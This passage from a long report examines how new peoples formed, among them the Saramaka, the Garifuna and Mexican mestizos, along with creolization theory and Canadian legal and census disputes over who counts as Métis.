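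Mintz and Price thought that such exchanges began immediately, even on the ships, and that a new culture formed within a colony's early years. Later captives then had to learn it, much as newcomers learned the existing language under Mufwene's founder principle. In their view, the captives' common African heritage was mostly a set of deep assumptions, such as the belief that a diviner can find the cause of a misfortune. But the twins are an invented example, and when Mintz and Price wrote, nobody had counted the slave voyages well enough to know how mixed the crowds of captives were.

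### What the slave-trade records show

Later historians consulted those records. In *Transformations of African culture in the Atlantic world*, the American historian John Thornton (1998) argued that the captives met fewer barriers to passing on their culture than Mintz and Price believed. Many found enough people from their own nation to keep a language alive.

Gwendolyn Midlo Hall explains why this was likely in *The Clustering of African Ethnicities in the Americas* (2005). A slave ship usually filled its hold at one or two ports on a single coast and sailed to a single American port, because more captives died the longer they stayed on board. Different coasts dominated the trade at different times, so people from the same region arrived in waves. Before about 1650, nearly all captives came from two regions, Greater Senegambia and West Central Africa. Planters also bought people in groups.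 The historian Gabriel Debien traced the purchases of two large sugar estates, where managers bought ten, twenty or thirty people at a time, often all from one nation.

NC Anchor, an online history of North Carolina, reports an estimate that 69 per cent of the Africans in the Atlantic trade before 1700 came from West Central Africa, as did about 38 per cent from 1700 to 1800. If captives had been mixed at random, the chance that any two both came from that region would have been 48 per cent in the earlier period (0.69 × 0.69) and 14 per cent in the later one. The actual chance was higher because captives from the same region were clustered on ships.

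Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers add up the same figures. Suppose a planter buys ten people from each of ten ships, and each ship comes from a different coast. Everyone arrives with nine others from the same coast, but the final inventory lists ten origins, none with more than a tenth of the slaves, which looks like the crowd that Mintz and Price described. Timing also matters, because if the purchases take forty years, the last ten people join others who were born on the plantation and already have a language and customs of their own.

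Captives from the same coast were not necessarily one people, either. Hall points out that "Mozambique" was a label for various peoples in Brazil, and that clerks used "Congo" and "Angola" inconsistently. Alexander Byrd argues in *The Slave Trade from the Biafran Interior to Jamaica* that some identities and practices that historians have taken for transplanted local cultures actually developed on the march to the coast. If so, captives could arrive with a shared African identity that their parents had never had.

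The two sides agree on more than their quarrels suggest. Thornton concluded that even where captives kept a language and culture going, what they passed on "was not the original African culture", and that they readily changed and combined what they had. Some historians of Africa go further, arguing that peoples had mixed in this way within Africa long before the Atlantic trade, so the mixing in the Americas was nothing special. Price and others reply that few ordinary migrations or conquests brought strangers together so suddenly and under such unequal power.

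Price (2017), in *Créolisation, Creolization, and Créolité*, found broad agreement in the field that African ethnicity mattered at some times and places in North America but tended to fade fairly quickly as a way for slaves to identify themselves. He is a party to the dispute, and his summary supports his side. He has also written that scholars' present-day politics still influence their histories of slavery, which is hard to deny when the question is whether Black Americans should trace themselves to Africa or to the plantation. But his summary is about identity, which can fade while parents still pass on other things, such as Kongo songs, to their children.

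### The Saramaka

The Saramaka of Suriname are Maroons, descendants of people who escaped slavery and set up their own communities. Herskovits and Price both did fieldwork among them but drew nearly opposite conclusions. Herskovits ranked the peoples of the Suriname forest among the most African in the Americas, while Price came to regard the Saramaka as a people who had created themselves there. Jacques Arends, in *Language and Slavery*, dates the formation of the people and their language to the first years of Dutch rule, between 1667 and 1690.

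*Runaway Slaves in Latin America and the Caribbean* reports that the first Maroons in any colony came from many African societies and had no common language. In Suriname this variety was limited because Dutch ships of the period bought most of their captives on the Slave Coast, around present-day Benin, or at Loango, north of the Congo River.

Saramaka call the age of escape and war "First-Time". Older men know most about it and tell it in fragments, because they regard the knowledge as dangerous. Price spent years collecting these accounts and comparing them with Dutch archives for his book *First-Time* (1983). The Matjáu clan, for instance, whose name is the Saramaka form of "Machado", trace their beginnings to a plantation revolt. A colonial history records that in 1690 the slaves of a planter named Machado killed him and fled with everything there.

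Other clan names, such as Nasí, from the Nassy family, also go back to plantations. A clan consists of the people descended through women from a founding band of runaways. Akan and Kongo captives were familiar with this rule of descent, though Dahomeans traced descent through men. So the rule may well be African, but the clans were new groups, each founded by people who had suffered under the same master and run away together.

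| Part of Saramaka life | What the founders brought | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Clans | Descent through women, for some of the founders | Membership based on bands of runaways |
| Language | African words and the use of tone | A creole with mostly English and Portuguese words |
| Religion | Gods, songs and ritual languages from several parts of Africa | A single religion that uses them all, with spirits the Maroons met in the Suriname forest |
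| Patchwork cloth | Perhaps a taste for certain patterns | The technique, which women developed from imported trade cloth |

Similarities between customs can be misleading evidence of ancestry. Saramaka women used to sew narrow coloured strips into cloaks that look strikingly like the strip-woven cloth of Ghana. But when Price and the anthropologist Sally Price arranged surviving pieces by date, they found that the style had developed in Suriname from earlier patchwork that looked quite different, long after the last Africans arrived. Similarly, Price (2009) remarks that Maroon music sounds African but matches no particular African music.

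The ritual languages are better evidence for Herskovits, because many of their words must have come from Africa. Saramaka specialists use one called Papá, which has many words from the Slave Coast, and another called Luángu, which takes its name and much of its vocabulary from the Kongo region. But a Saramaka of any ancestry can now learn the rites that use these languages, and people do not form separate Papá and Luángu communities.

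The Saramaka fought the colonists for decades and in 1762 won a treaty that recognized their freedom, a century before the Dutch abolished slavery in Suriname. In return they promised, as Maroons elsewhere did, to hand over future runaways, though they often avoided doing so. The promise still created a boundary of the kind Barth wrote about, because runaways who could have become Saramaka before the treaty were now officially to be sent back.

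Memory of the war still does much to unite the Saramaka. A New York Review of Books review of Price's later book on the chief Alabi quotes a Saramaka saying that those who forget their ancestors' deeds risk being "returned to white folks' slavery". The Saramaka therefore trace their history as a people to their ancestors' escape, and do not see themselves as continuing any African people.

The Saramaka case is good evidence that captives could build new institutions quickly, since the Saramaka did so in one of the places where the pressure to imitate Europeans was weakest. However, it is not an independent test of Mintz and Price's theory, because Price had Suriname in mind when he helped write it.

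### The Garifuna

The Kalinago, whom Europeans called Caribs, had kept colonists off most of the Caribbean island of St Vincent. During the seventeenth century, Africans reached the island from wrecked slave ships, by fleeing Barbados in small boats, and as captives of Kalinago raiders. They had children with the Kalinago and took up much of their way of life, including growing cassava and flattening their infants' foreheads. The flattened foreheads also made them easy to tell from slaves. In time they outnumbered the other islanders and largely lived apart from them. The British called them Black Caribs, and their descendants now call themselves Garifuna.

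The Garifuna language is Arawakan in its grammar and most of its basic words, and belongs to an Indigenous language family that extends deep into South America. It also has many words from Carib, an unrelated mainland language, and some from French, including the numbers from four upwards. Men and women traditionally use different words for a few things, such as "I", which is *au* for men, from Carib, and *nuguya* for women, from Arawakan. Very few words are African, although genetic studies have generally found that most Garifuna ancestry is African. The Garifuna's African ancestors took most of their words from their hosts on St Vincent, who had never enslaved most of them, whereas the captives' descendants in Haiti took most of theirs from their masters.

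Whether the Black Caribs had continued or replaced the Kalinago affected their claim to land on St Vincent. Britain acquired the island by treaty in 1763, and planters wanted the fertile land where the Black Caribs lived. In 1795 the planter and politician William Young published an account that described the Black Caribs as African intruders who had seized the island from its true natives. On this account, they had no native title to the land. Young had an obvious interest in the account, and the Black Caribs' language is evidence against it, because people who had simply conquered the Kalinago would have had little reason to raise their children to speak Kalinago.

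The Black Caribs went to war against the British in 1795 with French help, and lost. The British interned more than 4,000 of them on the small, dry island of Balliceaux, where about half died within months, mostly of disease. They sorted the prisoners by colour and sent some of the lighter-skinned ones back to St Vincent. In 1797 they shipped the rest to Roatán, off the coast of Honduras, and about 2,000 survived to land there. Their descendants spread along the coast from Belize to Nicaragua, and many have since moved to the United States.

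The Garifuna are a mixed people, and their Indigenous parent group, the Kalinago, still lives on Dominica and St Vincent. The Kalinago of Dominica stopped speaking their language about a century ago, and its closest living relative is Garifuna. The Garifuna have therefore kept more of the Kalinago's linguistic heritage than the present-day Kalinago have.

### Mexico: a mixed nation by decree

The Saramaka and Garifuna formed while fleeing colonial governments. In Mexico, after the revolution of 1910 to 1920, the government made it policy to form a mixed people. *Mestizaje* is the Spanish word for mixture, chiefly of Europeans and Indigenous people. Its best-known champion was the philosopher José Vasconcelos, education minister from 1921 to 1924. In *La raza cósmica* ("The Cosmic Race", 1925), he predicted that Latin Americans would merge what he counted as the world's four races into a fifth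 that would surpass them all.

Many educated people in Europe and the United States then believed that mixture made nations degenerate, and Vasconcelos told a largely mixed population that the opposite was true. But he did not value the ancestral groups equally. He expected people to choose partners by beauty, so that the types he thought ugly, including many Black and Indigenous people, would gradually disappear. He also wrote that the Indian had no way into the future except through modern culture and Latin civilization.

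The Mexican government commissioned murals of the Aztec past for public buildings, while teachers in its new rural schools taught Indigenous children in Spanish and often punished them for speaking anything else. The best-known criticism of this approach came from the anthropologist Guillermo Bonfil Batalla. In *México profundo* (1987), he argued that many supposed mestizos descended from Indigenous communities whom officials, priests and employers had pressed into giving up their identity, sometimes while they went on farming, eating and healing much as before. He called this "de-Indianization" and attributed it less to mixture than to people learning to stop calling themselves Indian.

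If Bonfil is right, the mestizo nation replaced Indigenous peoples in name and self-understanding but continued much of their daily life. The praise of mixture also made the loss hard to protest, because someone who insisted on being Zapotec or Maya seemed to be holding back a nation that had supposedly already included them. In Brubaker's terms, the state promoted a category and used its schools to turn it into a group, whereas the Métis had acted as a group before any state recognized them. The state succeeded with most of the population, but more than seven million Mexicans still speak an Indigenous language.

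Other governments have used mixture in a similar way. *When Were We Creole?*, Malouf's review of essays edited by the anthropologist Charles Stewart, describes how Portuguese nationalists after the Second World War defended keeping their colonies by using the Brazilian sociologist Gilberto Freyre's idea that the Portuguese had a special gift for mixing with other peoples. After independence, Cabo Verdeans made the same idea part of their national identity, partly to distinguish themselves from Africa.

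### Creolization without a single root

Caribbean writers have also celebrated mixture, but most of them began from the plantation, where it was plainly not harmonious. In *The Development of Creole Society in Jamaica, 1770–1820* (1971), the Barbadian poet and historian Kamau Brathwaite argued that people who settled or were born in Jamaica had made a society that was neither purely British nor purely West African. He used "creole" for anyone born in the place and committed to it, whether white or Black, free or enslaved. Masters and slaves lived side by side in that society, but its organization benefited the European minority.

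Brathwaite later contrasted the West Indies, where nearly everyone had come from elsewhere, with Mexico, where only the Europeans were newcomers and they had to break an established culture. He did not think creolization had ended in one blended culture. As colonial rule weakened, he saw people turning towards several ideals, including a European one, an African one and the culture of the ordinary folk.

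In *Creolization in the Making of the Americas*, the Martinican writer Édouard Glissant (2008) describes creolization as a process with no end. He contrasts three kinds of arrival. The armed migrant came with weapons and power, the household migrant came with his stove and family pictures, and the African came "naked", with only traces of his languages and gods. Irish and Italian immigrants could preserve whole traditions, but Africans had to build from these traces and whatever they found around them. Glissant thinks the results were therefore unpredictable, unlike those of *métissage*, or simple crossbreeding.

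Glissant also rejects the picture of identity as a single root that kills everything around it. He prefers the image of the rhizome, which he took from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. A rhizome is a plant stem that spreads sideways and sends out roots in every direction. On this view, asking which ancestor a creole people really continues is a mistake, because the people has no one main root and keeps changing as it meets others.

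Some linguistic findings fit Glissant's account well, such as the single words in Guinea-Bissau's creole that come from several languages at once. His claim about unpredictability fits the evidence less well. Blasi and colleagues could predict much of a creole's word order from its lexifier, and Tria and colleagues' simple model separated most of the places where creoles formed from those where they did not. The broad outlines of a creole language may be fairly regular, even if nobody could have predicted zydeco, the Louisiana music that Glissant admires.

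Peoples are also less open than Glissant's image of the rhizome suggests. Saramaka clans keep their First-Time stories from outsiders, and Glissant met Creole speakers in Louisiana who tried to protect their distinctness, and a community of Black and Indigenous descent that fiercely guarded its isolation. He presents openness partly as a hope and defends utopian ideals as necessary for change. But people who have lost most of their land and language may have good reason to want a firm boundary.

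He is also wrong to write that Europeans slaughtered all the Caribs and Arawaks of the islands except for a handful on Dominica. He omits the Garifuna, who fit his description of a people built from traces better than almost any other people.

### How far the word can stretch

By the 1990s, scholars were applying the term "creolization" beyond the Caribbean. The Swedish anthropologist Ulf Hannerz applied it to a world of movement and mixture, and the American historian James Clifford wrote that "we are all Caribbeans now". Folklorists have also broadened their use of the term. According to Baron and Cara's *Creolization as Cultural Creativity* (2019), scholars increasingly see creolization as a process that takes place wherever cultures meet.

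Stewart thought this had gone too far. He argued that the word is no longer useful if it covers eating a Big Mac in Tokyo or joining a Madonna fan club in Singapore, and he proposed keeping it for cases of major restructuring. Two linguists in his collection distinguish such restructuring from borrowing, explaining that speakers rebuild a whole language much more rarely than they add a foreign word to it.

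The German anthropologist Stephan Palmié also objected on moral grounds. As Malouf quotes him, he warned against believing that the Caribbean's "truly dreadful colonial history" somehow foreshadows the life of well-off cosmopolitans who choose what to consume. The American sociologist Mimi Sheller similarly wrote that creolization cannot be separated from forced transport and racial terror.

Kabir (2023), in *The Creolizing Turn and Its Archipelagic Directions*, replies that scholars who would confine the word to the Caribbean have misread Palmié. Palmié objected to borrowing the word while emptying it of its original meaning, but he accepted that it could apply in the main areas of European overseas expansion. Kabir's geographical argument is strong. The Portuguese founded Ribeira Grande, on the Cabo Verdean island of Santiago, before Columbus sailed, so a definition limited to the Caribbean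 would exclude what Kabir calls the first creole settlement of that expansion.

Restructuring seems a better test than place. It includes Cabo Verde and the Saramaka but excludes the Big Mac. It does not require coercion, and a definition that did would rule out in advance that free people could produce the same kind of result. The Norwegian anthropologist Thomas Hylland Eriksen, another contributor to Stewart's book, also suggests specifying what kind of mixing took place. One group may absorb another completely, or absorb its culture while the ethnic boundary remains. Two groups may merge into a third or settle into a fixed hierarchy, or one may wipe out the other. Vasconcelos blurred these differences when he praised mixture.

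The process can also reverse. Since the 1990s, many people of Indian descent on Mauritius have strengthened their ties to Hinduism or Islam and to ancestral homelands, and have formed political parties based on those ties. The island's Creoles cannot easily do the same, because slavery cut most of them off from any particular African homeland.

### The crime and the people who came of it

Michel-Rolph Trouillot, a Haitian anthropologist, called the cultures that slaves and their descendants made a "repeated miracle". Anyone who values these cultures has to accept that neither they nor the people who live by them would exist without the slave trade. A Saramaka woman today would never have been born if her ancestors had stayed in Africa, because they would have had children with other partners. Parfit gave this difficulty its standard form in *Reasons and Persons* and called it the non-identity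 problem.

In *The View from Here* (2013), the American philosopher R. Jay Wallace argued that if I am unconditionally glad of my life and the things I love, I am committed to affirming whatever was necessary for them, even when it was terrible. By this reasoning, someone who is wholeheartedly glad to be Saramaka cannot wholly regret the slave ships.

But a woman who has a child after a rape can love the child without reservation and still wish that nobody had attacked her. These attitudes are consistent, because loving someone is different from preferring, on balance, the history that produced them. Wallace might answer that her love still leaves her unable to wish the whole past away, and that may be how she feels. But her love doesn't make the rape any less wrong, because it was wrong for what the rapist did to her.

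The slave trade was wrong for the same kind of reason. Traders kidnapped people, chained them and let many of them die, and no later song or language makes up for what was done to them. It would still have been wrong if some trader had foreseen the Saramaka and sincerely wished to bring them about. The planters deserve no credit for the Saramaka either. They worked hard to prevent such a people from forming, by selling relatives apart and sending soldiers against the Maroon villages, and the Saramaka exist because their ancestors overcame those efforts.

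Without the slave trade, millions of Africans would have lived out their lives at home and had other descendants, who would have made their own songs and languages. Nobody can say what these would have been, so comparisons omit this loss and count only what the new peoples created, as if nothing would have existed otherwise.

The non-identity problem weakens one argument for reparations. If the descendants of slaves would not otherwise have existed, it is hard to say that the slave trade made them worse off. They can still claim, as heirs, what their ancestors were owed and never received, and they can claim for wrongs committed after they were born. The Garifuna have a more direct case as a people because they already existed, with a name and land, when they were deported from St Vincent in 1797. The deportation harmed a people who would otherwise have gone on living there.

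In his essay *The Muse of History* (1974), the St Lucian poet Derek Walcott addressed both the ancestor who sold him and the ancestor who bought him. He refused to forgive either, but gave "strange and bitter and yet ennobling thanks" for the joining of two worlds. Similarly, the Garifuna of Belize re-enact their ancestors' arrival each November by landing on the beach in boats loaded with drums and cassava. They celebrate the landing without expressing gratitude to the British.

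## Courts, censuses and surveys: who decides that a people exists

Judges and officials often have to decide who belongs to a people such as the Garifuna or the Métis today, because claims to land, hunting rights and self-government depend on membership. Historians can describe how these peoples formed without settling who belongs to them now. Canada's courts have examined this question in unusual detail because the constitution names the Métis without defining them.

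### A moose near Sault Ste. Marie

On 22 October 1993, Steve Powley and his son Roddy shot a bull moose near Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario. Neither had a licence. Steve tied a tag to the moose's ear with his Métis association membership number and a handwritten note that the meat was for the winter. A week later, Ontario charged both men. The province did not enforce its rules on moose tags and seasons against Status Indians, who are registered by the federal government under the Indian Act, but it recognized no Métis right to hunt.

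The Powleys relied on section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982, which affirms the rights of Canada's Aboriginal peoples and lists those peoples as the "Indian, Inuit and Métis peoples". They won in every court, up to the Supreme Court of Canada in *R. v. Powley* (2003). The judges held that "Métis" in section 35 means distinctive peoples who, in addition to their mixed Indigenous and European ancestry, developed their own customs, way of life and recognizable identity, separate from those of their forebears. Mixed ancestry alone is therefore not enough. This partly agrees with Andersen's view that mixture cannot define the Métis, but the judges kept mixed ancestry as part of the definition.

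Anyone who claims a Métis right must meet three criteria.

1. Self-identification: the person identifies as a member of a Métis community, and did not begin doing so just to gain the right.
2. Ancestral connection: the person's ancestors belonged to a historic Métis community, by birth, adoption or other means. The judges required no minimum share of ancestry.
3. Community acceptance: the present community accepts the person, mainly on the evidence of past and continuing participation in its culture. Belonging to a Métis political organization is not enough.

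These criteria cover self-understanding, descent and recognition by others. The judges required all three, so someone who fails one has no claim, however well he meets the other two. The scores for the invented uplanders and coastal people, by contrast, were added together.

The criteria also assume that a community exists. The historian Arthur Ray reconstructed the one at the Sault from trading-post journals and a surveyor's report of 1846. He concluded that people of mixed ancestry there had a distinct sense of identity by then, and that both Indians and whites regarded them as a separate people. After a treaty opened the area to settlers in 1850, many moved to the edges of town or onto reserves. The trial judge called the community largely invisible from then until the 1970s. The Supreme Court judges wrote that it "went underground, so to speak, but it continued".

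That is difficult to prove, because a community in hiding and one that has dissolved can leave equally few documents. At the Sault, censuses from the 1860s to the 1890s showed Métis families still living in the area, and other records described them fishing, hunting and trapping. The judges also made this proof easier by looking for continuity more in practices such as hunting than in the community as a whole.

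### A later date for a later people

The same court had ruled in *Van der Peet* (1996) that a First Nation's practice is protected only if it was integral to the people's culture before contact with Europeans. No Métis community could pass this test, since none existed before contact.

Ontario proposed to keep the pre-contact date and trace Métis rights to what the Métis' Indigenous ancestors had done before Europeans came. The judges in *Powley* refused, because this would deny that the Métis were a full people with practices of their own. They chose a later date, when Europeans took effective political and legal control of an area. At Sault Ste. Marie this was just before 1850. A practice now qualifies if it was integral to a Métis community before Europeans took control and has continued since. Hunting for food was no less a Métis practice because the Ojibwe had done it too.

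The judges therefore treated the Métis as both new and Indigenous. Métis rights rest on the customs of earlier Métis, and the judges insisted that these rights could not be reduced to Indian ancestry. But the judges also based these rights on the Métis' "direct relationship to this country's original inhabitants". In this report's terms, the Métis continue First Nations by descent but are a separate people.

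These two grounds are in some tension. If a community's customs before European control are what count, it is not obvious why it also needs Indigenous ancestry. A settlement of runaway French sailors might have formed beyond the reach of colonial law and developed an equally distinctive way of life, but it would have no rights under section 35. Legally, ancestry matters because the constitution protects Aboriginal peoples and names the Métis among them.

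The date also means that a community of mixed descent that formed in 1900 could have its own language, customs and marriage rules and still fail the test. Barth would count it as a people. The test determines who holds a constitutional right, and a people can exist without that right.

### The wider meaning in *Daniels*

Thirteen years later, in *Daniels v. Canada* (2016), the court used "Métis" much more broadly. The case concerned an older constitutional provision that gives the federal parliament power over "Indians". Federal and provincial governments had long disagreed about which was responsible for the Métis and for non-status Indians, people who identify as First Nations but whom the federal government does not register. The court ruled that both groups fall under federal power.

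The court did not require a distinct people for this purpose. It said that "Métis" can refer to the historic Red River community or to anyone of mixed European and Aboriginal heritage, and that there was no need for consensus on who is Métis. It also dropped the requirement of community acceptance, because government policies such as residential schools had cut many people off from the communities that might have accepted them.

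The two rulings are consistent because they interpret different provisions. A woman whose grandmother lost touch with her relatives at a residential school might count as Métis under *Daniels* but have no Métis hunting right under *Powley*. *Daniels* settled only which government has authority and gave nobody membership in a Métis nation, but Andersen and Gaudry criticized it for bringing back the racial definition that the Métis had long fought. They are right about the wording, which is easily misread as declaring everyone of mixed ancestry to be Métis.

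### Self-government at Red River

Governments can also recognize a people by making agreements with it. According to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *The Powley decision*, Canada signed a self-government treaty with the Manitoba Métis Federation on 30 November 2024. The federation governs the Red River Métis, and its president, David Chartrand, traces the effort to the events of 1870.

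The treaty needs an act of parliament, and the government introduced the bill for it, C-21, on 12 February 2026. If the bill passes, the treaty will be the first self-government treaty with any Métis government (Rollason, 2026, *Bill aims to give MMF self-government treaty with Canada*). The bill had not reached second reading, the first full debate, when the House of Commons rose for the summer in June. Chartrand describes it as one step in building institutions that the federation will keep building anyway (Walker, 2026, *Bill C-21 delay won't halt Red River Métis self-government, MMF says*). Several First Nations leaders had questions about consultation, treaty rights and jurisdiction.

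Both positions are reasonable. The federation wants Canada to recognize a government that its members already have. First Nations with treaties covering the same region want to know what powers that government will have there. Those powers depend on the terms of the federation's treaty, not on whether the Métis are a people.

### The dispute over Ontario

The Powleys' victory concerned one town. In 2017 the Métis Nation of Ontario and the provincial government recognized six more historic Métis communities. Many western Métis deny that these communities belong to the Métis nation, and the Manitoba Métis Federation left the Métis National Council, the umbrella body of Métis governments, largely over this issue. Many First Nations in Ontario deny that these were ever separate communities.

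The dispute has already affected legislation. An earlier self-government bill, C-53, covered the Ontario, Alberta and Saskatchewan organizations. O'Toole, who studies Métis land claims and is a member of the Manitoba federation, urged a parliamentary committee to remove Ontario from the bill because the identity of the Ontario organization's members was in dispute. The bill lapsed in January 2025.

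The council had meanwhile set up a panel of four Métis experts, one appointed by each of its member governments. According to the Métis Nation of Ontario, the panel spent a year gathering more than 50,000 pages of evidence, hearing more than 160 people and visiting the communities. In its final report, published in April 2025, the panel found that all seven communities met the national definition of the Métis and belonged to the Métis homeland. The evidence included political alliances with the western Métis and scrip records showing family ties between Ontario and the west.

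Most of the responses from other Indigenous organizations were hostile.

- The Chiefs of Ontario (2025), who speak for the province's First Nations, objected that the panel had reviewed only five sources that challenged the Ontario organization but more than sixty documents and submissions from it.
- Métis Nation–Saskatchewan (2025) rejected the findings and held that the communities contradict the national definition.
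- Métis Nation British Columbia (2025) did not see its own kinship ties reflected in the report.
- The Manitoba federation, in the Manitoba Métis Federation's *MNC Expert Panel Report Riddled with Errors that Undermine Nationhood*, called the outcome a foregone conclusion.

The chiefs also cited the Métis National Council, which announced that it "cannot approve or endorse" the report. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the council's stated reason was that the recommendations went beyond its mandate, and it did not call the findings false. The complaint about sources is more serious, because a panel can read 50,000 pages and still be misled if one side supplied most of them. *Visions of the Nation*, a University of Saskatchewan review based on interviews with scholars, also raised concerns about the quality of the Ontario organization's research.

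However, more documents may not end the dispute. Under the national definition, which Métis governments adopted in 2002, a Métis person identifies as Métis, is distinct from other Aboriginal peoples, has ancestors in the historic Métis Nation and is accepted by the Métis Nation. The last condition works well when an individual applies to a body that everyone recognizes, but it becomes circular when a whole community's place in the Nation is disputed. The Ontario communities' acceptance of their own members counts only if those communities already belong to the Métis Nation. Otherwise only the western governments' acceptance counts, and three of those governments have refused to endorse the panel's finding.

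The dispute has practical consequences. In 2026 a regional community affiliated with the Ontario organization bought about 320 acres along the Mississagi River, and Mississauga First Nation rejected the claims to territory and harvesting that went with the purchase. In the Chiefs of Ontario's *Ontario Regional Chief Abram Benedict Stands with Mississauga First Nation* (2026), Benedict supported the First Nation, arguing that the river lies within its traditional and treaty lands.

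### The exchange of October 2026

On 26 October 2026, First Nations leaders met the prime minister and provincial premiers in Ottawa, the first such meeting in more than twenty years (Morrisseau, 2026, *First meeting in over 20 years between First Nations and First Ministers*). Cindy Woodhouse Nepinak, national chief of the Assembly of First Nations, used the word "pretendians", a term for people who falsely claim to be Indigenous. Accounts of what she meant differ. 102.9 CHTM's *MMF pushes back against national chief's comments* reports that she used it while discussing people denied First Nations status, and suggested that many people who identify as Métis have First Nations roots. Métis Nation British Columbia's *MNBC Strongly Condemns AFN National Chief's Remarks About Métis Belonging and Identity* (2026) interprets her as applying it to the Métis themselves.

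The remark about roots has a real argument behind it. Until 1985, a woman with Indian status lost it if she married a man without it, and her children usually had no status. Some of their descendants may call themselves Métis only because the law shut them out of their First Nation. If so, counting them as Métis hides a wrong done to First Nations and makes those nations look smaller than they are.

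The Métis Nation of Ontario answers in its *Statement* (2026) that the Métis emerged through ethnogenesis before Canada was a country, and that recognizing one people's rights takes nothing from another's. It also appeals to Anishinaabe history. In 1849 Anishinaabe and Métis together opposed mining companies at Mica Bay on Lake Superior. The Anishinaabe chief Shingwaukonse let his Métis kin choose between his protection and speaking for themselves, and he accepted their decision to stay separate.

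The story of Shingwaukonse is good evidence for a distinct group around the Sault, since a chief does not offer such a choice to people he already leads. It is weaker evidence for the other six communities. The claim that rights do not compete is also too simple. Recognizing one people need not diminish another, but two peoples who hunt the same animals or claim authority over the same river may well have to share, or one may have to give way. On the other side of the dispute, having First Nations ancestors does not make the Métis a branch of the First Nations. The court had already accepted in 2003 that a people can have such ancestors and be distinct from them.

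### Births and changed answers

A census requires much less proof of identity than a court does. Canada's census records people as First Nations, Métis or Inuk based on their own answers.

| Source | Ancestry required | Acceptance required |
|---|---|---|
| *Powley* | In a historic Métis community | By the present community |
| *Daniels* | Mixed ancestry may be enough | None |
| National definition of 2002 | In the historic Métis Nation | By the Métis Nation |
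| Census | None | None |

The number who answer "Métis" has tripled since 1996, the first census to ask about identity in this way.

| Year | People identifying as Métis | Average yearly growth since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 204,000 | – |
| 2001 | 292,000 | 7.4 per cent |
| 2006 | 390,000 | 5.9 per cent |
| 2011 | 452,000 | 3.0 per cent |
| 2016 | 588,000 | 5.4 per cent |
| 2021 | 624,000 | 1.2 per cent |

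Births cannot explain most of this growth. The demographer Éric Guimond estimated that births alone can increase a population by at most about 5.5 per cent a year, even with very large families and few deaths. Métis numbers grew faster than this for ten years. The rest of the growth must come mainly from what Guimond calls ethnic mobility, in which people change their own answers from one census to the next or parents report a different identity for their children than for themselves.

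If births had exceeded deaths by 1.5 per cent of the population every year, the 204,000 people who answered "Métis" in 1996 would have grown to about 296,000 by 2021. That leaves roughly 328,000 people, just over half of the 2021 total, who changed their answers or descend from people who did. At a generous 2.5 per cent, the remainder is still about 246,000. These are net figures, so they miss people who stopped answering "Métis" and were offset by others who started. The 2011 count is also less reliable than the others because it comes from a voluntary survey.

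People who newly report being Métis on the census may be correcting the record. After 1885 many Métis hid their identity, and a historian's report in the Powley case found that officials at the Sault undercounted them, partly because families did not want to be known as Métis. Their great-grandchildren may now be reporting an identity their families always knew about. But this explains the growth in some regions better than in others. Between 2006 and 2016 the Métis count rose by 51 per cent nationally, compared with 149 per cent in Quebec and 124 per cent in the Atlantic provinces, both far from the plains.

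Métis Nation British Columbia has about 34,000 registered citizens, while more than 113,000 people in the province identify as Métis. Some of those not registered may be eligible but have never applied, and others may have no link to any Métis community; the census does not distinguish between these groups.

### One ancestor in the seventeenth century

The sociologist Darryl Leroux studied some of the new claims in *Distorted Descent* (2019). He read online forums where people of French descent discuss their family trees, and examined two large organizations in Quebec whose members call themselves Métis. He found three ways people claim an Indigenous identity. Some descend from an Indigenous woman from the seventeenth century, others reinterpret a French woman of that period as Indigenous, and still others rely on a relative who was not their ancestor.

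Even a genuine ancestor of this kind makes up very little of a claimant's ancestry. A family tree has 4,096 places twelve generations back, so each place accounts for about 0.02 per cent of the ancestry. The same woman may appear several times, but ten appearances would come to only a quarter of one per cent. Because the early French colony was small, a large share of French Canadians descend from the same few women, so such an ancestor does not distinguish a claimant from neighbours who consider themselves simply French Canadian.

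Leroux also traced both organizations to campaigns against Indigenous land and territorial negotiations. This gives reason to suspect their motives, but their genealogies could still be accurate. The stronger objection is that people can share descent from one Indigenous woman without ever having formed a community. In 2018 the Quebec Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a man from one of these organizations because the evidence did not establish a historic Métis community in his region.

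One reply from Leroux's critics is that *Powley* sets no minimum share of ancestry, so a small percentage disqualifies nobody. This is correct, but the ancestor must still have belonged to a Métis community, and few of these seventeenth-century women could have. Another reply, from Bouchard and his colleagues, cites records of nineteenth-century families in the Ottawa Valley whose neighbours regarded them as distinct. Leroux's findings about remote ancestors do not refute these records, which must be assessed separately.

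A third reply comes from the expert panel on Ontario. Leroux wrote or co-wrote all five opposing reports the panel reviewed. The Manitoba federation had commissioned two and First Nations bodies the other three. According to the Métis Nation of Ontario, the panel objected to research by people who had never visited a community or met its members. This is a fair criticism of judgments about whether a community exists today, since archives may not record its life, but it has little force against findings about someone's ancestors, which depend on parish registers. Who paid for the reports also matters little if anyone can check the registers, and the panel's own evidence came largely from an interested party too.

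### Feeling continuous with the past

Social psychologists have studied how members see their group's past. Fabio Sani and six colleagues developed a questionnaire in *Perceived collective continuity* (2007), in which people rate how far they agree with twelve statements. Some statements are about cultural continuity, such as whether the group has passed its traditions and values down the generations. Others are about historical continuity, or whether the main periods of the group's history are connected. A person can perceive one kind of continuity without the other. For example, a German might believe that the country's values changed completely after 1945 but that its post-war history grew directly out of what came before.

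People who saw more continuity also tended to identify more strongly with the group and to see it as more of a unit. This correlation does not show whether seeing a long shared past makes people feel attached to a group, or whether attachment leads them to see the past as more connected than it was.

Later work suggests that people feel continuity partly because they need to. In an experiment by Sani, Herrera and Bowe (2009), people prompted to think about their own death then saw more continuity in their nation. Anouk Smeekes and colleagues (2018) surveyed people in 27 countries and found that those who worried about their group's future felt more nostalgia for its past, and that this nostalgia was associated with a stronger sense of continuity. The sense of continuity can therefore grow while the historical record stays the same.

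In *When groups have a lot to lose* (2011), Jetten and Hutchison found that people who saw their group as having a long, continuous history were more likely to resist merging it with another. One explanation is that they expected the merger to end that continuity. If so, assurances that both groups will live on in the new one may not persuade the members who care most about the past.

Such a survey could show whether Métis people today feel continuous with the bison hunters of 1840, and how strongly. That would be direct evidence of how they understand themselves, which is where outsiders can least easily overrule a people. It would not show that they descend from those hunters or that anyone else must recognize them. Members of the Quebec organizations that Leroux studied might report feeling as continuous with a historic Métis people as families from Red River do.

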